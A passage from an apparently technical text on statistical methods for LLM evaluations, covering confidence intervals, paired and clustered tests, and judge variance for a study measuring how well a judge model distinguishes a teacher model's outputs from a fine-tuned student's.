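Chance affects the results for individual categories more. If the noisy-prompt category has about 32 kept pairs, a judge with no ability there would have an expected absolute advantage of 0.07. A category with 120 held-out prompts, such as coding, would keep about 64 pairs, and the expected absolute advantage would be 0.05. A bar chart of absolute advantages by category will show apparent residual differences in every category, even where none exist, and the smallest categories will tend to have the tallest bars.

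Averaging absolute advantages makes the bias worse, because positive and negative errors no longer cancel. Hasan's trained classifier for the fine-tuned Qwen student was right 58.3 percent of the time on safety-boundary prompts, 54.2 percent on noisy ones, 47.9 percent on formatting and 45.0 percent on general questions. It was right exactly 50 percent of the time in each of the other six categories. The average accuracy is 0.505, an advantage of 0.005. If Hasan had averaged the ten absolute advantages instead of the accuracies, the result would have been 0.020, about four times as large.

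A confidence interval built from absolute values can miss the true advantage in every experiment. The bootstrap, a popular method, draws many new samples of size n, with replacement, from the observed verdicts, calculates the estimate for each, and takes the range of the middle 95 percent of the estimates as the interval. With 25 rounds, a sample can get no closer to half right than 12 or 13 right answers, so its absolute advantage is always at least 0.02. The lower limit of the interval is therefore at least 0.02 too. If the judge is guessing, the true advantage is zero, so the 95 percent interval never contains it. The same happens with any odd number of rounds.

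Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the absolute value is less harmful, but it hides the direction of the result. A judge that is right in 40 of 100 rounds has a signed advantage of −0.10, with a Wald interval of −0.196 to −0.004. The interval around the absolute value is 0.004 to 0.196, which looks like weak evidence that the judge can identify the teacher, even though it picked the student's response more often. The judge may prefer the student's writing, or someone may have swapped the labels.

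The remedy is to report the signed advantage with its interval, from which a reader can derive a range for the absolute value. If the signed interval lies entirely above zero, the range is the same interval. If it lies entirely below, dropping the minus signs and swapping the ends gives the range. If it contains zero, the range runs from zero to the absolute value of whichever end is farther from zero. For example, 48 right out of 100 has a signed Wilson interval of −0.115 to 0.077, so the range for the absolute advantage is 0 to 0.115. A range derived this way contains the true absolute advantage at least as often as the signed interval contains the true signed advantage.

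An evaluator who wants to reverse a reliably wrong judge's answers has to make that decision using data other than the test rounds, because choosing the better direction on the test rounds is the same as taking the absolute value of the estimated advantage.

### Judges that err more on one source

A single accuracy can conceal two very different error rates. The advantage is (a − b)/2, where a is the rate of answering "A" on A's outputs and b the rate on B's. If an experimenter runs a fixed number of rounds with each source, a and b are separate proportions, each with its own sampling error. Bowyer and colleagues, whose work the next subsection takes up, name a suitable interval that Newcombe published in 1998. It starts from two Wilson intervals, l₁ to u₁ for a and l₂ to u₂ for b:

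lower limit for a − b = (â − b̂) − √((â − l₁)² + (u₂ − b̂)²)

upper limit for a − b = (â − b̂) + √((u₁ − â)² + (b̂ − l₂)²).

The difference is smallest when a is low and b is high, so the lower limit uses the distances in those directions. Halving both limits gives the interval for the advantage. The general technique of combining separate intervals this way is called MOVER, for "method of variance estimates recovery".

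Mitropolsky and colleagues used both Wilson and MOVER intervals for their imitation games, which they call the Generalized Turing Test. Their nine models include Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and smaller models such as Ministral 8B. The judging model questions an unknown partner for up to 40 turns, then answers 1 if it believes the partner is a copy of itself and 0 if not. Every model judged copies of itself and imitations by the other eight, which makes 81 combinations, or cells. The nine cells involving only Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 40 trials each, and the other 72 had 25 each, for a total of 2,160 trials.

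The rates in this experiment are often extreme. GPT-5.4 recognized a copy of itself in 7 of 39 usable trials (an estimated rate of 0.179, with a Wilson interval of 0.090 to 0.327) and accepted Gemini's imitation in 2 of 38 (0.053, with an interval of 0.015 to 0.173). The estimated advantage is therefore 0.063, and the formula above gives an interval of −0.012 to 0.139. Pooling the trials into 43 right answers out of 77 would give a wider Wilson interval, −0.053 to 0.164, because pooling does not account for how consistent GPT-5.4 was in nearly always answering 0.

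The separate rates also explain why the advantage is small. A judge that answers 1 to its own copies only 18 percent of the time cannot have an advantage above 0.09 against any imitator, even one that it never accepts. All eight of GPT-5.4's advantages over imitators use the same estimate of self-recognition, so if that estimate is too low by chance, all eight are too low.

Mitropolsky and colleagues summarize the 72 comparisons between different models in a graph, with an arrow from imitator to judge whenever the estimated advantage is zero or less. This rule uses only the point estimates, although a comparison with 25 trials on each side has a standard error of up to 0.07, and one with 40 has a standard error of up to 0.056. The graph has no arrow from Gemini to GPT-5.4, because the estimate is 0.063. It has an arrow from GPT-5.4 to Claude Opus, which recognized itself in 39 of 40 trials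 and accepted GPT-5.4's imitation in all 40, giving an estimate of −0.0125 with an interval of −0.064 to 0.033. The graph treats the two pairs differently even though both intervals contain zero, so the data do not establish in either case that the judge can tell itself from the imitator.

Sampling error can easily add or remove arrows. If a judge's true advantage is exactly zero, the estimate will be positive nearly half the time, and the graph will omit an arrow that belongs there. A true advantage of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.07 produces a false arrow about one time in four. These errors affect tests of whether the relation is transitive, meaning that if A can pass for B and B for C, then A can pass for C. Mitropolsky and colleagues found that, at the zero threshold, A could pass for C in slightly under 60 percent of the cases where A could pass for B and B for C. Some of the failures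 may be real, but false or missing arrows would produce failures even if the true relation were perfectly transitive.

Mitropolsky and colleagues acknowledge that single cells are uncertain, and they put more weight on aggregate scores, which combine how often a model fools the others with how well it judges them. The scores range from 0.445 for Ministral 8B to 0.769 for Gemini. Averaging over eight opponents makes them far more stable than any single arrow, and their order broadly agrees with external rankings. None of the intervals corrects for the number of cells examined at once.

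### The dispute over normal approximations

Miller bases confidence intervals for model evaluations on the central limit theorem. Under this theorem, the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve. For right-or-wrong scores, the resulting interval is the Wald interval. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary in ordinary cases, because the theorem applies to any scores with finite variance once there are enough questions.

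Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that many evaluations are too small for intervals based on the central limit theorem. They cite benchmarks with only tens or hundreds of expensive questions, and large benchmarks that researchers divide into small parts. In simulations, they drew true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and generated datasets of 3 to 100 questions. With 100 questions, the nominal 95 percent Wald interval contained the true accuracy 92.5 percent of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of their nominal coverage, while Wilson and Bayesian intervals performed well at every size.

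Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller less than the papers' titles suggest. They accept the normal approximation for thousands of questions, and Miller recommends at least 1,000. They decline to name a sample size at which the approximation becomes safe, because it depends on the case. They mainly argue that the alternatives are as easy to use, no worse with large samples and much better with small ones. This argument is strongest for a single accuracy, where the Wilson interval takes one line of code. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a software library that computes Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals and statistical power.

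However, the 92.5 percent figure overstates the problem for a small distinguishing advantage, because it is an average over all accuracies and the Wald interval does worst near 0 and 1. For a guessing judge, an exact binomial calculation shows that the Wald and Wilson intervals each contain the true accuracy of 1/2 in 94.3 percent of experiments with 100 rounds and 95.7 percent of experiments with 25 rounds. Using the Wald interval for an overall accuracy near 1/2 therefore does little harm.

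The objection does apply to the separate rates a and b, which can be extreme even when the advantage is small. In the trials where Claude Opus judged GPT-5.4, the rates were 39/40 and 40/40. The Wald method estimates zero sampling error for the second rate, and its interval for the advantage is −0.037 to 0.012. Newcombe's interval, −0.064 to 0.033, is twice as wide. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian interval here because they consider Newcombe's harder to implement, though it takes only a few lines of code once the two Wilson intervals are known.

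### The Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each accuracy is before the data are seen, and uses the data to update it to a posterior distribution. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats all accuracies from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After k right answers in n rounds, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. The 95 percent credible interval is the middle 95 percent of this distribution. *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025) describes the Jeffreys interval, which adds 1/2 instead of 1 to the counts of right and wrong answers.

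For 310 right answers out of 534, both versions give an interval of 0.038 to 0.122 for the advantage, the same as the Wilson interval to three decimals. Given the prior and the assumption of independent verdicts, the true advantage has a 95 percent probability of lying in this range. Many people mistakenly interpret a confidence interval this way. The posterior also gives the probability that the advantage is above zero, which is about 0.9999 for 534 kept pairs and 0.996 for 267.

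For two separate rates, a and b, an evaluator repeatedly draws a random value of each from its posterior, takes half the difference, and reports the middle 95 percent of the results. For GPT-5.4 judging Gemini, this gives about −0.01 to 0.13, close to Newcombe's interval.

The usual objection to Bayesian intervals is that the prior influences the answer. Bowyer and colleagues reply that a uniform prior lets the data determine the result, and that in their tests with mismatched priors the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal ones. But a uniform prior on accuracy gives only 4 percent probability to an advantage between −0.02 and 0.02, and someone who expects a good imitation would start with a higher probability.

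A more skeptical evaluator could start as if 100 earlier rounds had produced 50 right answers. For 15 right out of 25, the posterior mean advantage is then 0.020, compared with 0.093 under the uniform prior. For 310 right out of 534, it is 0.068 under the skeptical prior and 0.080 under the uniform one. An evaluator with only a few dozen verdicts should therefore state the prior and show the result under at least one other.

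## Testing whether two advantages differ

Testing the claim that fine-tuning reduced the advantage from 0.158 to 0.081 requires a standard error for the difference between the two advantages. Two common shortcuts skip this calculation, and both can mislead.

### Two unreliable shortcuts

Testing each advantage against zero and comparing the results does not show whether the two advantages differ. Suppose a judge identifies the teacher in 116 of 200 comparisons with one student and in 110 of 200 with another. The advantages are 0.08 and 0.05, with p-values of 0.02 and 0.16. Only the first is significant at the 5% level, but the difference between them is 0.03, with a standard error of 0.05, so chance could easily have produced it.

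The statistician Andrew Gelman described this mistake in a blog post, *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”* (2005), and developed the point in an article with Hal Stern the next year. In the post, he compares estimates of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first is clearly significant and the second is not, but the difference between them, 15 with a standard error of 14.1, is not significant. Even very different p-values can come from similar results. *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) notes that p-values of 0.2 and 0.005 are only 1.53 standard errors apart. If they come from two identical experiments, this gap is about 1.1 standard errors of the difference.

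In *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Attia, Diab and Solorio (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Arabic poetry and tested it on 150 Egyptian idioms three times, changing only the random order of the answer options. Accuracy rose by 10.00, 8.00 and 2.67 percentage points. Only the first gain was significant on its own (p = 0.008), although it exceeded the second by three idioms.

The same caution applies to Hasan's comparison of prompt categories. If the judge saw 1,000 pairs, the signed advantages of even two of the largest categories, with about 64 kept pairs each, would have to differ by about 0.17 to be significantly different.

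The other shortcut is to check whether the two confidence intervals overlap. With 1,000 pairs, the Wilson intervals for Hasan's two advantages are 0.121 to 0.194 and 0.038 to 0.122. They overlap slightly, yet the difference between the advantages has a p-value of 0.006, because independent errors partly cancel. If each estimate has a standard error of s, their difference has a standard error of √2 × s, so the difference must exceed 1.96 × √2 × s, or 2.77s, to be significant at the 5 percent level. The intervals separate only when the estimates are more than 3.92s apart. Requiring separation therefore amounts to testing at about the 0.6 percent level.

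Checking whether one estimate lies outside the other's interval is too lenient a test, because a difference of only 1.96s is enough to pass it. With 500 pairs, the original student's estimate of 0.158 lies outside the fine-tuned student's interval of 0.021 to 0.138, but the difference is not quite significant.

### The difference between 0.158 and 0.081

For two independent samples, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors. With 1,000 pairs, the standard errors are 0.0187 before fine-tuning and 0.0214 afterwards, which gives 0.0284 for the difference. Dividing the fall in advantage, 0.077, by this gives z = 2.7, and the 95 percent interval for the fall runs from 0.022 to 0.133. With 500 pairs, z drops to 1.9 and the interval runs from −0.001 to 0.157.

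The same test applies to the whole-sample advantages, which count the pairs that the swap-consistency filter dropped. These fell from 0.102 to 0.043.

| Pairs judged | Filtered advantages: z | p-value | Whole-sample advantages: z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 0.006 | 3.5 | 0.0004 |
| 800 | 2.4 | 0.015 | 3.1 | 0.002 |
| 500 | 1.9 | 0.052 | 2.5 | 0.013 |

For the filtered advantages, the result is significant at the 5 percent level if the judge saw about 510 pairs or more, but Hasan does not report the number of pairs. The strength of the evidence barely changes around 510 pairs, and a p-value of 0.052 is still some evidence of a fall. However, a p-value of 0.006 would justify much more confidence that there was one.

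The whole-sample difference is smaller (0.059), but it is stronger evidence because its standard error is much smaller (0.017 with 1,000 pairs). The counts for these pairs show what the filter had discarded.

| Student | Right in both orders | Conflicting verdicts | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 424 | 356 | 220 |
| After fine-tuning | 310 | 466 | 224 |

The number of pairs that the judge got wrong in both orders hardly changed. Fine-tuning mainly replaced consistent right answers with conflicting ones, as one would expect if the student became harder to recognize. However, the 110 additional conflicts affect the filtered result only by reducing the number of pairs that remain.

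An evaluator should choose the whole-sample advantage before anyone sees the verdicts, rather than run both tests and report the one with the lower p-value.

### The reported 49 percent reduction

Hasan divides the fall of 0.077 by the original 0.158 and reports a reduction of about 49 percent. A relative reduction is useful because it is the same in both conventions, whereas an absolute difference is twice as large in the doubled one. But the relative reduction's uncertainty comes from two estimates, and the smaller one has a large relative error.

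A simple way to approximate a confidence interval for the ratio of the two advantages is to use the ratio's logarithm. The standard error of an estimate's logarithm is roughly the estimate's standard error divided by the estimate. With 1,000 pairs, this gives 0.118 before fine-tuning and 0.265 afterwards, which combine to 0.290. The ratio is 0.508, and its natural logarithm is −0.676. Adding and subtracting 1.96 × 0.290 and converting back gives a 95 percent interval of 0.29 to 0.90, which corresponds to a reduction of 10 to 71 percent. With 500 pairs, the interval runs from a 14 percent increase to a 77 percent reduction.

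The approximation fails when either advantage is close to zero. A negative signed advantage has no logarithm, and near zero a single verdict changes the logarithm sharply. A baseline close to zero also makes the ratio itself unstable, which is a more basic problem. Suppose the judge is right 54 times out of 100 before fine-tuning and 52 times afterwards. The advantage falls from 0.04 to 0.02, a reduction of 50 percent. With two fewer right answers before fine-tuning, the reduction would be zero, and with four fewer it would be undefined.

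A mid-twentieth-century method by the statistician Edgar Fieller handles both problems by testing each candidate ratio r. If r is the true ratio, the later advantage minus r times the earlier one has a true value of zero. For independent samples, the standard error of this quantity is √(s₂² + r²s₁²), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors before and after fine-tuning. Fieller's interval contains every r for which the observed quantity is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. Solving a quadratic equation gives the two ends.

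| Pairs judged | Reduction, filtered (log scale) | Reduction, filtered (Fieller) | Reduction, whole sample (Fieller) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 to 71% | 16 to 76% | 30 to 80% |
| 500 | −14 to 77% | −1 to 87% | 16 to 89% |

A negative reduction is an increase. Fieller's interval includes a reduction of zero (r = 1) exactly when the test of the difference is not significant, because the test used to construct the interval is the same as the test of the difference at r = 1. The log-scale interval can give a different result from that test when the difference is close to the threshold for significance.

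If the baseline is not significantly different from zero, Fieller's method does not give a finite interval. In the example with 54 and 52 right answers, it excludes no ratio. This is correct, because the data do not show any advantage to reduce. The difference is still well defined, with an interval of −0.12 to 0.16, so an evaluator should report it first and add a percentage only if the baseline is many standard errors from zero. Hasan's baseline is that far from zero even with 500 pairs, but "49 percent" still implies much more precision than the study has.

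### Comparing verdicts prompt by prompt

So far the calculations treat the two students as if they had answered different prompts. In fact both answered the same held-out prompts, and the judge compared each with the same teacher answers. Some of those answers are probably easy to recognize whichever student's answer appears beside them. The two advantages then tend to be too high or too low together, and their difference varies less than the independent formula assumes. In general,

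variance of the difference = s₁² + s₂² − 2 × covariance,

where the covariance measures how far the two estimates err in the same direction.

McNemar's test, from 1947, uses this pairing for right-or-wrong verdicts. Suppose a judge gives one verdict per student on each of 100 prompts:

| | Right after fine-tuning | Wrong after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 51 | 15 |
| Wrong before | 5 | 29 |

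The judge was right 66 times before fine-tuning and 56 times afterwards. On 80 prompts the result was the same for both students, so the difference of ten comes entirely from the other 20, the discordant prompts. The judge was right only before fine-tuning on 15 of these and only afterwards on 5. If the two true accuracies were equal, each discordant prompt would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would have a probability of 0.041, so the fall is significant. Treating the samples as independent would give a p-value of 0.15.

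With many discordant prompts, comparing (b − c)²/(b + c) to a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom approximates this calculation, where b and c are the two discordant counts. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) subtracts 1 from the absolute difference before squaring, a continuity correction that makes the test slightly more conservative. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), which compares detectors of machine-written text, uses the corrected version for 25 or more discordant cases and the exact coin-toss calculation for fewer.

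The totals alone do not determine the p-value. Suppose the discordant counts were 35 and 25, with 31 prompts right both times and 9 wrong both times. The accuracies would still be 66 and 56 percent, but the p-value would be about 0.25.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, show how much pairing can help when two models are nearly the same. They tested Llama-3.1 8B Instruct on 25,282 benchmark items with and without a compressed number format that saves memory. The original configuration alone solved 1,241 items and the compressed one alone solved 1,042, a difference in accuracy of 0.79 percentage points. A test that treated the two sets of results as independent would give z = 1.8, while the paired test gives 4.2. Rerunning the original configuration also changed the result on 331 items, but these split almost evenly, 163 to 168. A large number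 of discordant items is therefore not evidence of a change unless clearly more of them go one way than the other.

Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided test because they are looking only for deterioration. A one-sided test halves the p-value when the result goes in the expected direction. For Hasan's filtered advantages with 500 pairs, it would reduce the p-value from 0.052 to 0.026, so an evaluator who wants a one-sided test has to choose it before seeing the data.

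Pairing often reduces the standard error less than it does for two versions of one model. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 questions. Pairing reduced the standard error of a difference from about 0.016 to 0.013, but 5 of the 15 comparisons were significant with or without it. Pairing could help even less with distinguishing advantages, because a judge with an accuracy near one half may be guessing on most prompts, and independent guesses about two students are uncorrelated.

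Repeating the judgments can help in that case. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates random variation in a model's answers from variation due to the choice of questions. Averaging repeated answers reduces only the first kind. In one comparison of two training runs on 500 software tasks, an unpaired analysis found no meaningful difference. A paired analysis gave z = 1.7, and also averaging over five successive checkpoints raised z to 3.5. If a judge's verdicts vary from call to call, averaging several verdicts per prompt would have a similar effect.

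### Bootstrapping prompts with the filter

McNemar's test does not fit Hasan's filtered results well, because a prompt can pass the filter for one student and fail for the other. With 1,000 pairs, somewhere between 178 and 534 prompts passed for both. Restricting the test to those prompts would discard still more data, and the result would apply only to an even more selective set.

A bootstrap can handle the filter if it resamples whole prompts:

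1. Resample the prompts with replacement. Each prompt brings along all four of its verdicts, from two students and two orders.
2. Apply the swap-consistency filter again, separately for each student.
3. Calculate both filtered advantages, both whole-sample advantages and the differences between them, keeping the signs.
4. Repeat this several thousand times to get an interval for each difference.

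Keeping the four verdicts together preserves the correlation between the students, which resampling each student's kept pairs separately would destroy. Applying the filter again to each resample lets the coverage vary, as it would in a new experiment. This makes little difference to the interval for one filtered advantage, but it matters for the whole-sample advantage, which depends directly on the coverage. A bootstrap limited to the kept pairs could not estimate the error of the whole-sample advantage.

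A paired test can also compare whole-sample advantages directly. On each prompt, the evaluator subtracts one student's score (1/2, 0 or −1/2) from the other's. The average of these differences is the change in the advantage, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of prompts. A permutation test, which Kübler and colleagues recommend for scores with more than two values, avoids the normal approximation. The evaluator repeatedly swaps the two students' scores at random on each prompt and counts how often the resulting average difference is at least as large as the observed one.

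### What the published totals can settle

The published figures for Hasan's study are not sufficient for any of these paired analyses, which require the verdicts for each prompt or at least a table counting each combination of the two students' results.

The published totals still put bounds on z. The standard error of the whole-sample difference is largest if the judge tended to be right about one student on the prompts where it was wrong about the other. With 1,000 pairs, this least favorable arrangement of the published counts gives z = 2.6, and the most favorable gives z = 11.6. So if the judge saw 1,000 independent prompts, the fall in the whole-sample advantage is significant regardless of how the verdicts on the two students are paired. Even the filtered difference has a z of about 2.1 in its own worst case.

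With 500 pairs, z for the whole-sample difference is 1.8 in the worst case, just short of the 1.96 needed for significance. It would fall below 1.96 only if the correlation between the two students' scores were below about −0.6, which is unlikely because the same teacher answer appears in both comparisons. Hasan is therefore probably right that fine-tuning made the teacher harder to identify, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

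### Comparing more than two advantages

An evaluator who compares several students, or several categories of prompts, has many chances to find a difference that isn't there. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and tested all six pairs. At least one false difference appeared in 19 percent of simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, lowered this to about 4 percent. In the comparison of six real models, only three of the five differences that had been significant remained so after the correction.

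Ten categories make 45 possible comparisons, so the Bonferroni threshold for Hasan's category results would be a p-value of about 0.001. To meet it, the advantages in two categories with 64 kept pairs each would have to differ by nearly 0.29, more than three times the fine-tuned student's overall advantage.

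## What counts as an independent observation

The intervals and tests so far assume that one verdict carries no information about any other. Evaluations of text often break this assumption in one of these ways:

- Prompts from one template ask for similar answers, so a habit that gives a model away tends to appear in all of them or in none.
- Paraphrases of one question have even more in common.
- A classifier may judge the teacher's response and the student's response to the same prompt separately.
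- Several responses that a model gives to one prompt repeat much of their content.
- Repeated calls to the judge about the same text mostly reproduce its first verdict.

Verdicts related in this way form a cluster. A thousand clustered verdicts can provide only as much information as a few hundred independent ones, in which case the usual confidence interval is too narrow. Clustering does not usually bias the estimated advantage.

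### The design effect

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance in verdicts that comes from differences between clusters. It is zero if verdicts in the same cluster are no more alike than verdicts from different clusters, and one if verdicts in the same cluster always agree. For a judge near chance, ρ = 0.2 means that two verdicts from one template are both right or both wrong about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if they were independent.

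In a cluster of m verdicts, each one correlates with m − 1 others. This multiplies the variance of the average by

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The effective sample size is the number of verdicts divided by the design effect. Suppose 1,000 prompts come from 100 templates, ten from each, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the prompts carry as much information as about 357 independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of √2.8 = 1.67, which makes the interval two thirds wider. Writing more prompts from the same templates would help little, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 100/0.2 = 500.

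Hasan labeled some of the template-based prompts by paraphrase group, but the description of the prompt suite does not give the number of templates or groups. One can still calculate how large the design effect would have to be to overturn each result.

| Result | Design effect that removes significance, 1,000 pairs | 500 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered advantage of 0.081 is above zero | 3.7 | 1.9 |
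| Filtered advantage fell from 0.158 | 2.0 | already not significant |
| Whole-sample advantage of 0.043 is above zero | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| Whole-sample advantage fell from 0.102 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

If the judge saw 1,000 pairs from 100 templates and ρ was 0.2, the swap-consistency filter would leave five or six pairs per template, and the design effect for the filtered results would be about 2. The interval for 0.081 would widen from 0.038–0.122 to 0.023–0.138, and the p-value for the fall would rise from 0.006 to about 0.05.

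The thresholds for the two falls are probably too pessimistic, because they ignore the pairing. Both students answered prompts from the same templates, so much of a template's effect cancels in the difference. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, notes that when models are compared on shared prompts, a design effect for separate groups of prompts would correct in the wrong direction. The thresholds should instead depend on how strongly the differences between the students correlate within a template.

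### How large the correlation can be

Templates can make most of a benchmark redundant. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests models on questions about industrial maintenance, with about 45 questions built from each rule. Across 30 models, the correlation between results on questions from the same rule (ρ) was between 0.87 and 0.91, and the design effect was about 40. Accounting for this correlation increased the margin of error for a model with 75 percent accuracy from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

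A model's scores on translations of one question are correlated, somewhat like its scores on paraphrases. On a benchmark of 250 math problems in ten languages, Miller found that treating each problem's translations as a cluster made the standard error 1.88 times as large. This is a design effect of 3.5, which implies a ρ of about 0.28. In contrast, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that clustering by prompt barely changed the standard errors for Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers, because its users rarely submit the same prompt.

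Even a tiny correlation matters if the clusters are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared models of similar rank on a benchmark with about 859 questions in each of 14 subjects. The median ρ for the differences between two models was only 0.001, but at this cluster size it gives a design effect of nearly 1.9. The highest ρ, 0.036, gives about 32. None of these studies measured how well a judge identifies a text's source, so an evaluator has to estimate ρ from the judge's verdicts.

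Dependence can also make the usual interval too wide. A classifier that always gives both responses to a prompt the same label is right about exactly one of them, so its accuracy is 50 percent in every sample and has no sampling error. Hasan's trained classifier for the fine-tuned Qwen student may have done this often, because it scored exactly 50 percent in six of the ten prompt categories. If its verdicts had been independent coin tosses, the probability of six or more such scores would have been below one in a thousand.

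### Standard errors and bootstraps for clusters

A cluster-robust standard error does not require a separate estimate of ρ:

1. Score each verdict 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and subtract the overall accuracy.
2. Add up the results within each cluster.
3. Square the cluster totals and add the squares together.
4. Take the square root and divide it by the number of verdicts.

If the verdicts in a cluster are unrelated, positive and negative deviations tend to cancel, and the cluster-robust standard error is close to the usual one. If the verdicts agree, the deviations add up to large cluster totals, which make the cluster-robust standard error larger. Suppose 100 templates each produce ten prompts, and a judge is right on every prompt from 58 templates and wrong on every prompt from the other 42. The usual standard error for these 1,000 verdicts is 0.016, but the cluster-robust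 one is 0.049, the same as for 100 independent verdicts.

The cluster bootstrap works like the ordinary bootstrap, except that it resamples whole clusters and keeps every verdict in each cluster it draws. Chandrahas's software library includes this method. The only change needed in the paired bootstrap for comparing two students is to resample templates instead of prompts.

The clusters should be the largest units that the evaluator drew independently. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) wrote six paraphrases of each question in two sets of 30, so he resampled whole questions. If several questions had come from one template, the template would have been the right unit.

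Both methods tend to understate the error when there are few clusters. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns about benchmarks that draw on only two to ten sources. A suite of 1,000 prompts built from five templates has the same problem, and adding more prompts from those templates will not fix it. A mixed model instead estimates the variance between clusters as a parameter. But Mandujano Reyes found in a simulation with weakly clustered right-or-wrong scores that the fitted variance could be exactly zero, which hid the clustering.

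### Noise from prompts, responses and judge calls

More data of one kind reduces only some of the noise. A new set of prompts would give a somewhat different advantage because some prompts reveal the source more clearly than others. The models could also write different responses to the same prompts, and the judge could give different verdicts on the same responses. (A trained judge also varies between training runs.) Write P, R and J for the variances that the prompts, the responses and the judge's randomness contribute to a single verdict. With n prompts, K pairs of responses per prompt and L judge calls per pair, the variance of the estimated advantage is

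P/n + R/(nK) + J/(nKL).

More calls per pair reduce only the last term, more responses per prompt reduce the last two, and more prompts reduce all three. Near chance, the three variances add up to about 0.25. The next table uses invented values of 0.05 for P and 0.10 each for R and J.

| Prompts | Response pairs per prompt | Judge calls per pair | Total calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
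| 500 | 1 | 1 | 500 | 0.022 |
| 500 | 1 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.018 |
| 500 | 10 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.012 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.007 |

For the same number of judge calls, new prompts give the most precise result. If an evaluator has only 500 prompts, no amount of repetition can bring the standard error below 0.010.

Repeated judge calls often add even less than in this example. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) asked seven open models ten times each whether a response matched a reference answer. On the main set of items, ρ for repeated verdicts was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten verdicts were worth 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Treating them as ten independent verdicts would typically make the standard error 2.8 times too small. An evaluator who repeats the calls should average the verdicts and count the average as one observation.

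In Wang's comparisons of two models on MATH500, a set of math problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from randomness in the answers. For two training runs compared on a set of software tasks, it was about one sixth as large. For those runs, averaging 36 answers per task would reduce the total standard error by about three quarters.

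Averaging works best combined with pairing. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, a difference between two models typically had to reach 11 percentage points to be significant. Either pairing or averaging alone lowered this to 8 points, and both together lowered it to 2 to 4 points.

These results may not apply to a distinguishing advantage, since Wang studied only tests with correct answers and did not account for clusters of questions. Temperature also affects whether the questions or the answers contribute more noise. On another programming benchmark, the answers contributed more at a temperature of 0.8 and the questions more at 0.2. Hasan's models answered at low temperature, so sampling more responses to the same prompts would probably have helped less than adding prompts.

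An evaluator who samples several responses per prompt also has to decide whether to report a rate per prompt or per response. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses a safety test with five responses to each of 328 prompts. The testers reported that four prompts produced at least one failure, which gives an interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent for the rate per prompt. They did not report how many of the 1,640 responses failed, so nobody can calculate the rate per response, which matters more to users.

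### The choice of judge

Repeated calls to one judge do not show how much the result depends on the choice of judge. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) estimated that dependence, along with the effects of items and of the wording of the judge's instructions. In applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent smaller than the corrected ones, so the corrected intervals were about two to three times as wide.

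In the safety application, three judges rated 141 responses. Differences between the judges' average ratings accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance in the overall result, and disagreements about particular items accounted for another 16.7 percent. The wording of the instructions contributed less than 0.5 percent on its own.

Adding items cannot remove the error from relying on one judge. Messing shows this with Chatbot Arena matches, using the average over three judges and five versions of the instructions as the target. A standard 95 percent interval from one judge and one version had reasonable coverage with 100 matches, but with 2,000 matches it contained the target only 78 percent of the time, because it had narrowed around that judge's average.

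An interval for a distinguishing advantage needs this correction if the claim is about language-model judges in general, but the variation between judges cannot be estimated from one judge. Hasan's 0.081 describes a single judge, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For a claim about that judge, the choice of judge is not a source of error, and Messing notes that the corrected interval is too wide when the judges are fixed. Messing's advice to average over several judges also fits poorly with Hasan's definition of indistinguishability, which depends on the strongest judge in a class. The average could be small even if one judge identified the teacher easily.

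Kaplan found that most of the noise came from the tested model's own variability and little from the judge. This seems to contradict Messing, but Kaplan used the same judge before and after fine-tuning, so any constant bias canceled out. The fall from 0.158 to 0.081 was also measured with one judge, so it may depend less on the choice of judge than either advantage does. A different judge could still respond to other features of the text and produce a larger or smaller fall.

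### Which prompts the result describes

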